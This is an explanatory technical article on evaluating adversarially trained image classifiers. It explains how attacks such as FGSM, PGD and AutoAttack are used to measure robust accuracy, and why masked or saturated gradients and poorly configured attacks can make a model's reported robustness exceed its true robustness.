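# Apparent and true adversarial robustness: how adversarially trained image classifiers are evaluated and where their scores mislead

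## What adversarial training does and what robust accuracy measures

Adversarial training is a method of training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. An image classifier is a neural network that takes the colour values of a picture and computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible class, such as "cat" or "truck". It predicts the class with the highest logit. A network that classifies ordinary pictures almost perfectly can fail on nearly all of them after small, calculated changes. A picture altered in this way, so that the network misclassifies it, is an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that classified 99.2% of new handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an attack that computes the changes in a single step.

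Researchers report the success of adversarial training as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The term does not specify the attack, and the choice of attack can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

### Threat models, norms and the size of a change

A robustness claim means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this statement the threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, and ask that it cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Most work on adversarial training assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and knows how the defence works. Cryptographers likewise assume that the attacker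 knows how a cipher works, because a cipher that depends on keeping its design secret is not very safe. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

Capabilities come down to a limit on the size of the change. Take an image x with correct label y, a classifier f and a perturbation δ, which holds one number for each colour value in the image. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

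f(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  and x + δ is still a valid image.

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the size of δ, and ε is the perturbation budget. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive it divided by 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 in either direction on this 0 to 255 scale. An orange pixel with red 230, green 120 and blue 40 can end up anywhere between (222, 112, 32) and (238, 128, 48), a difference that few people would notice. But the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, with 17 options for each, which gives roughly 10^3780 possible images.

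The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of a little over 2 levels in every value, or of 127 levels in a single value if the rest stay the same. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Each budget therefore allows some perturbations that the other excludes, so a score under one norm cannot replace a score under the other.

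The budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main public leaderboard, takes values from the literature that should leave every image's true label unchanged. Larger budgets soon make the task meaningless. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey. Small-norm changes are also a narrow class of attack, since a real attacker could rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues defend the norm-bounded setting, arguing that it is precise enough to test and that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

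### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class; it is near zero when the network is confident and right, and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) }

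The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the two alternate. The training program takes a batch of images, attacks each one using the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. It must then compute new attacks for the next batch because the network has changed.

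No allowed perturbation could fool the network on the training images if the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, but neither condition holds on realistic data. The inner problem has many local maxima, and training uses whatever perturbation a short search finds. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, a classical result, to justify adjusting the weights using the attacked images. They concede that the theorem's assumptions fail for real networks and approximate attacks, but point out that the training loss fell steadily anyway. Adversarial training therefore trains the network on the perturbations that the training attack finds, with no guarantee of robustness to those it misses.

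### FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which states for every colour value how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Each value then moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

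x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. The linear case also shows how tiny changes can add up to a large increase in the loss. Suppose the gradient's average magnitude is 0.01 per value. With ε = 8/255, changing one value adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but changing all 3,072 values, each in the direction that increases the loss, adds nearly 1.

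The loss of a real network bends, however, and a direction that is right at x may be wrong a few levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL at x(t)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 they train with 7 steps of 2 levels each, the version known as PGD-7.

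Suppose one colour value begins at 120, so it can range from 112 to 128, and the random start puts it at 125. The gradient is positive, so the first step raises the value to 127. The gradient is still positive at the second step, which would raise the value to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128. By now the other 3,071 values have also moved, and the gradient for this one turns negative, so the third step lowers it to 126. FGSM would have moved the value from 120 to 128 and stopped.

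For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget. A tester can also run PGD from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. All this takes computing time because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

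### PGD-AT, TRADES and MART

Three training objectives recur in the literature. Below, x′ is the attacked version of x, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the weight of a term.

| Method | Loss to minimise on each training image | Quantity the training attack maximises |
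|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | CE(p(x′), y) | CE(p(x′), y) |
| TRADES | CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) | KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) |
| MART | BCE(p(x′), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)) | CE(p(x′), y) |

PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues, the min-max objective with PGD as the attack. The unaltered picture never enters its loss.

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from a piece of bookkeeping. An image can fail a robustness test because the network gets it wrong untouched, or because the network gets it right while a wrong answer lies within ε. Hence

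robust error = natural error + boundary error,

and TRADES gives each part its own term. The cross-entropy term asks for the right label on the clean image. The KL term asks that the prediction stay put when the image moves, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data, and since it does not involve the label it also works on unlabelled pictures. The training attack maximises that same KL term. It has to begin with a little random noise, because at x itself the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

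TRADES has a parameter, β, that adjusts the balance between robustness and clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images the model gets right. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones, finds that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinarily trained models than early ones did, but still fall well short of it, especially on harder datasets.

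MART comes from an experiment on the training images that a network misclassifies even without an attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and found that it misclassified 13% of its training images. When they retrained it without attacking those images, robustness on the test set dropped sharply. When they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked, robustness barely changed.

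MART accordingly concentrates on the difficult images. The factor 1 − p_y(x) scales the KL term by the network's doubt about the clean picture: an image whose correct class has probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one at 0.2 gets 0.8. MART also replaces cross-entropy with a "boosted" version,

BCE = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − the largest wrong-class probability at x′),

whose extra term penalises a strong runner-up. Wang and colleagues found that robustness fell when they removed the KL term or the weight, and also when they put plain cross-entropy back. They measured that robustness, as nearly everyone does, with an attack.

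### True and apparent robust accuracy

For n test images, write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 when it does not. Then

true robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ}

An image counts only if the network gets it right under every allowed perturbation, including no perturbation at all, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. An actual test tries one perturbation per image, the δᵢ that some attack A produces:

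apparent robust accuracy under A = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ}

Apparent robust accuracy is never lower than true robust accuracy, for a single image or on average, because the minimum over a whole set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. (By convention, an image that the network already gets wrong counts as wrong, whatever the attack does to it.) The robustness gap is apparent robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. The "robust generalization gap" in papers such as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) is a different quantity, robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images under the same attack.

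The inequality arises because a successful attack proves more than a failed one. Anyone can verify a success by confirming that no pixel value moved by more than 8 levels and that the network mislabels the altered image. After a failure, the tester knows only that the few points on the search path were harmless, out of some 10^3780. More random trials do not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Checking every possibility is also infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for a network with a single layer, meaning that no known method stays feasible as the problem grows. Formal verification can provide a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often loose.

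Ten images show how this plays out. A tick means that the network still gives the right label.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 9/10 |
| Weak attack (one step) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 7/10 |
| Stronger attack (many steps) | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 4/10 |
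| A different kind of attack | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 5/10 |
| Worst result for each image | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 3/10 |

An evaluation that used only the weak attack would report 70%. The stronger attack lowers this to 40%, though the network is the same. The third attack appears weaker than the second because it leaves the score at 50%, but it succeeds on image 7, where the second failed. This is why Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, instead of reporting the lowest score from any single attack. Counted this way, the score is 30%. The true value may be lower, because no one has shown that images 1, 4 and 9 are safe from other attacks.

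Real models also score differently under different attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At the 8/255 budget, it scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The gap is much larger for one of the TRADES networks, for which Zhang and colleagues measured 81.2% with their run of the Carlini–Wagner attack and 56.6% with 20-step PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit), is not inherently weak. Against the network of Mądry and colleagues, a PGD version of it came within a point of PGD-20, so readers can infer little from an attack's name about how strongly it was run.

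Mądry and colleagues offer a serious argument that accuracy under PGD is close to true robust accuracy. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where such searches do not reach, which the clustering cannot rule out.

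Some papers instead report attack success rate, the share of initially correct images that the attack breaks. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus this rate, so a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of about 48%. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a robust accuracy score already allows for some images failing, whereas one counterexample overturns a formal certificate for that image. A single new adversarial example therefore does not refute a published score. To show that a score is too high, a critic has to break images that the original test counted as safe.

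### The datasets

Nearly all the measurements come from six labelled image datasets. The budgets below are the usual ℓ∞ ones, given as fractions of the brightness range.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | house numbers from Google Street View | 32 × 32 | 10 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 8/255 |
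| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, finer categories | 32 × 32 | 100 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced photographs from ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | photographs from the web | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 is the main benchmark. Krizhevsky describes its test set as having 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, so one percentage point of robust accuracy is 100 images. MNIST's budget of 0.3, about 76 levels out of 255, is much larger than the others, but its digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. Papers often use slightly different values of ε. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use 0.031 where others use 8/255, which is about 0.0314.

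### Where a gap can come from

The attack may be too weak because it has too few steps, a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss. This problem is widespread. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and nearly all of them had lower robust accuracy than reported.

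Training can also leave a network with gradients that don't help an attack find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and running the attack for more steps may not overcome it. Carlini and colleagues warn of this particularly when evaluators test with the same attack they used in training.

Finally, the test images may have been altered before the evaluation. The inequality between apparent and true robust accuracy holds only if the attacker searches around the original image, and altering the image beforehand shifts the region searched. In *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-faced Attacks*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) made small changes to CIFAR-10 test images to make a network look robust. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT scored 51.72% on the original images and 82.81% on the altered ones.

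## Why an attack can fail when an adversarial example exists

PGD finds an adversarial example only if the gradient exists and isn't lost to numerical error. The gradient also has to point towards a misclassification, not merely a higher loss, and the attack has to take enough steps of a suitable size to get there. If any of these conditions fails, the search ends at an image the model still classifies correctly, and the tester counts the original as robust even when an adversarial example lies well inside the budget.

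### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect, which had three kinds of cause. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%.

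Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the derivative of the rounded value is zero. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so this one zero makes the whole product zero. The attacker can still change what the network receives by raising 118 to 121, which rounds to 128. Athalye and colleagues get around the missing gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which computes the prediction with the rounding in place but computes the gradient as though the rounding left the image unchanged. This makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

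Random gradients come from defences that randomly resize, crop or otherwise transform the image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random transformation may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random transformations at every step of the attack. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

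Vanishing and exploding gradients typically occur when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next, for instance to "clean" an image. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor from each round. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 to more than 600 million. Athalye and colleagues avoid this long product by searching only among images that the cleaning loop leaves unchanged, which they generate with a separate, differentiable function.

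Adversarial training normally adds no rounding, randomness or loops. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 47%, in line with the original claims. But attacks can also fail on ordinary, deterministic networks, and those failures matter more for adversarial training.

### Saturated loss and floating-point error

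The cross-entropy gradient has a simple form. For each class i, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1{i = y},

the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Take a network with three classes that gives an image the logits (2, 1, 0), where the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. The attack will push the first logit down and the other two up, the nearest rival hardest.

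Multiplying all the network's logits by 200 doesn't change which logit is highest for any image, so the predictions, the adversarial examples and the true robust accuracy all stay the same. This image's logits become (400, 200, 0), and the second class's probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Networks usually compute in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, which is called floating-point underflow. The probabilities become exactly (1, 0, 0) and the derivatives exactly (0, 0, 0). PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays at its random starting point no matter how many steps it runs.

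Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that the gradient for a correctly classified image is zero once the gap between the two highest logits exceeds about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision. In single precision, the part of the gradient that would push the correct class's logit down disappears earlier, at a gap of about 17. Single-precision numbers close to 1 are roughly 10⁻⁷ apart, so at that gap the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1.

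Their fix divides the logits by the gap before computing the loss:

L_MIFPE(z, y) = CE(T · z / Δ, y),  Δ = highest logit − second-highest logit.

MIFPE stands for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". T is a constant, which Yu and Xu set to about 1, and the attack treats Δ as fixed when it computes the gradient. In the example Δ is 200, so the division restores (2, 1, 0) and the derivatives −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, which lets PGD move again.

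Saturation on this scale occurs in published models. In one CIFAR-10 network, trained with neural level sets, the gaps run into the thousands. The network classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Yu and Xu measured 79.12% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.06% with MIFPE and the same number of steps. The lowest figure on the RobustBench leaderboard was 39.77%. The Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which contains no exponentials, gave 40.07%, so MIFPE has no special advantage against underflow.

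MIFPE does have an advantage on some networks where nothing underflows. For a network trained with "hypersphere embedding", the gaps are all below 1, yet accuracy was 61.43% under PGD with cross-entropy, 55.35% with the margin loss and 53.85% with MIFPE. Yu and Xu attribute such differences to rounding error, which they find is smallest when T is about 1. This explanation is doubtful because, when they attacked a TRADES network in half, single and double precision, the accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed, even though rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller in double precision than in single.

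More likely, rescaling changes which wrong classes the attack concentrates on. With logits of (0.02, 0.01, 0), the two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.333 and 0.330, so cross-entropy pushes both up almost equally, even though the attack may be unable to reach one of them. Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two, 0.01, changes the probabilities to 0.245 and 0.090, so the attack mostly pushes up the nearer class.

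The exact value of T matters little. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the value that makes the useful part of the gradient largest and recompute it at every step. For the logits (2, 1, 0), that value is about 1.15, which increases the useful part by 1%. On a large CIFAR-10 network, their refinement lowered the measured accuracy from 65.96% to 65.95%.

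### When one part of the gradient hides the other

The margin loss, z_max − z_y, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the network makes an error. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong-class logit and one that lowers the correct class's logit, and these can point in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead an attack, using a toy example with two classes and a single input value, x = 0, which the attacker may change by up to 2.

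Suppose that moving right lowers the correct class's logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's logit at a rate of 1. The combined gradient then points right, with a slope of 2. The attack follows it to x = +2, but the rival's logit has also fallen and the prediction is still correct. An attack that only tried to raise the rival's logit would have moved left and found the adversarial example at x = −2.

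Cross-entropy has the same weakness, since it equals log Σ e^zᵢ − z_y and the second term can dominate. Ma and colleagues found that, on the affected networks, PGD with cross-entropy did about as well as PGD that only lowered the correct logit. PGD that only raised the rival logit did better than both.

They turned this into an attack called margin decomposition. The attack uses only one of the two terms for its first 20 steps, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then uses the full margin loss for the remaining 80. On a CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training, accuracy was 45.32% under PGD and 44.70% under margin decomposition. On a network trained with "adversarial interpolation", it was 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under margin decomposition. AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced the second network's accuracy to 36.46%, so even 45.07% was too high an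 estimate of its robustness.

Label smoothing appears to be one cause. Ordinary training asks the network to give the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing asks for less and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes, which tends to flatten the wrong-class logits and leave the rival's part of the gradient weak. Ma and colleagues tested this directly by training the same network with and without it:

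| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

For the adversarially trained network, label smoothing added almost six points to the PGD score and nothing to the score under the better attack.

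The effect can be much larger when the training attack is weak. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks that began from large random noise. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with strong label smoothing, which they attribute to masking. Training with ten attack steps instead of one removed most of the effect.

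### Steps, step sizes and restarts

Sometimes an attack fails because it is badly set up, even though the gradients are fine. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2 levels, a colour value that starts at the bottom of its allowed range needs eight steps to reach the top, so PGD-7, which takes only seven, cannot get it there. Steps can also be too long. If each step is 16 levels, a value that may range from 112 to 128 only jumps between the two ends, even if the loss is highest at 120.

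When a search is stuck at a local maximum, random restarts can help only if some starting points lead elsewhere. The 73.05% that Ma and colleagues measured for adversarial interpolation already included five restarts of 100 steps each.

One measure of whether an attack has finished its search is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced. For an attack that started from the image x⁰ and has reached xᵏ, with g the gradient of the loss at xᵏ,

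FOSC(xᵏ) = max over ‖x − x⁰‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨x − xᵏ, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, g⟩.

Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. FOSC is how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the loss were linear from the current point. It is never negative, and a smaller value means a more complete search.

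For example, suppose an image has two colour values, the budget is 8 levels and the gradient is (0.01, −0.02) per level. The attack has changed the values by (+8, −3). The first term is 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 and the second is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, so FOSC is 0.10. This equals the gain still available, because the second value can go down by another 5 levels at 0.02 each. At (+8, −8), FOSC would be zero.

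Wang, Ma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by FOSC. The network was less accurate on groups with lower FOSC, and the relationship was nearly linear. FOSC is also easier to compare between images than the loss. As the attack went on, FOSC approached zero for all the images they tracked, while the loss levelled off at very different values.

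A high FOSC may also indicate a rough loss surface. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) includes a proof, for images with a single value, that the gradient must have changed direction during the attack if PGD has enough steps to reach the edge of the budget and FOSC is still above zero.

But a weak attack can also have a FOSC of zero. FOSC is zero at any local maximum of the loss, however low. It is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, as Wang, Ma and colleagues point out. For the saturated network with logits (400, 200, 0), FOSC is therefore 0, its best possible value, before the attack takes its first step.

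### A loss that rises without an error

Robust accuracy is based on classification errors, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, a proxy that can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. Suppose the attack can reach two images. On the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and two wrong classes 0.275 each, so the prediction is right and the loss is 0.80. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.48 and a wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.73. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first image and miss the adversarial example.

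With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class has more than half the probability, and a loss above 2.30 guarantees an error. Between those values, the prediction can be correct or wrong.

Training has the same mismatch, since the training attack usually also maximises cross-entropy. In a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) argues for treating adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, one in which the attacker and the defender do not optimise the same quantity in opposite directions.

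The margin loss avoids this problem because it turns positive exactly when an error occurs. But this is true only under the usual definition of an error, which a defence can change. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have a second "dummy" output for every class and count a prediction of "dummy cat" as "cat". An attack that pushes the dummy-cat logit above the cat logit achieves its objective, but the final answer is still "cat". On CIFAR-10, one such network had an accuracy of 62.71% under 100-step PGD and 58.61% under AutoAttack, but only 29.52% under an attack that lowered both logits together.

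### Indicators of Attack Failure

Most of these faults leave traces in the attack's record, such as a zero gradient or a loss that is still rising at the last step. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic tests for such traces and a fix for each.

| Failure | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
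| Random or noisy gradients | Over 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Implementation error | The final image is harmless, but an earlier one on the path was adversarial | Return the best image found |
| Attack has not converged | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
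| Attack ignores the defence | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete model |
| Attack is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the implementation error in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier image had fooled the network and the last one did not.

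The researchers reran the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then applied the repairs that the tests called for.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated outputs | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients, last image returned | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, last image returned | 32% | 0% |
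| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | No convergence, very small gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on the network without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | No convergence, stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation fails in the same way as multiplying the logits by 200, because it trains the network to saturate its output probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes did no better than the original attack and left accuracy at 99%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 0% when it used the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which works on the logits directly. For the ensemble diversity defense, the attack only needed to run for 100 steps instead of 10.

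These are mostly unusual defences that the researchers chose because their evaluations were known to be wrong, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about adversarial training. As a control, Pintor and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network, which had 48% accuracy and triggered none of the indicators. They then tested six more recent robust models, and on each model the unlimited attack failed for at least two of the ten images they tried. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

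That seems too strong. One of the six is a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images, and the unlimited attack failed on three or four out of ten images, depending on the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) applied plain PGD without a limit to the same model and reduced its accuracy to 0%. At the normal limit of 8/255, Yu and Xu measured 59.72% accuracy with MIFPE, close to the leaderboard figure of 59.53%. So the indicator detected a real fault in one attack at very large perturbation sizes, but there is no sign of a large gap between apparent and true robustness at 8/255.

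### The warning signs and what they miss

Long before these automatic tests, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients, which became the standard checklist:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack is the more thorough search, so if FGSM breaks more images than PGD does, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and has the gradients as well. If the gradients make the attack worse, they are misleading.
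- An attack with no size limit fails to bring accuracy to 0%. Such an attacker could replace the picture with a different one altogether, so any remaining accuracy is the attack's fault.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The suggested test tries 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, and a good attack should make use of the extra room.

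Gomes applied most of this checklist to a range of CIFAR-10 networks and used AutoAttack as the reference. The black-box attack was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. The figures are accuracies in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 unless a different budget is shown in the column.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | SPSA | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack |
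|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary training with gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |

The checklist flags adversarial interpolation, because PGD without a limit still leaves 4% accuracy and doubling the budget barely helps the attack. Feature scattering, which also uses label smoothing, is harder to judge. PGD beats FGSM, PGD without a limit reduces accuracy to 0%, and SPSA beats PGD by only half a point. The only suspicious result is that doubling the budget lowers accuracy by just 6 points, compared with more than 21 for the PGD-trained network. A reader who checked only whether accuracy fell would have passed feature scattering, even though its accuracy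 under PGD is 28.5 points higher than under AutoAttack.

The gradient-clipped network passes every check in the table. Its training used no adversarial examples and only capped the size of the weight updates. Its accuracy is 11.5% under PGD but zero under AutoAttack.

Passing these checks proves little because they mostly compare one attack with another. If FGSM and PGD both use a loss that saturates or whose gradient points the wrong way, both can miss many adversarial examples even though PGD still finds more than FGSM. A black-box attack may do worse than PGD because it had too few queries. Gomes gave SPSA 15 iterations, and SPSA's results depend heavily on such settings. Random search is weaker still because it misses rare adversarial examples.

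An attack can pass both checks on perturbation size and still miss adversarial examples within 8/255. When the perturbation has no limit, the attack may reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0% by turning the picture grey. Even a poor attack usually succeeds more often with a larger budget, because adversarial examples become more common further from the original image.

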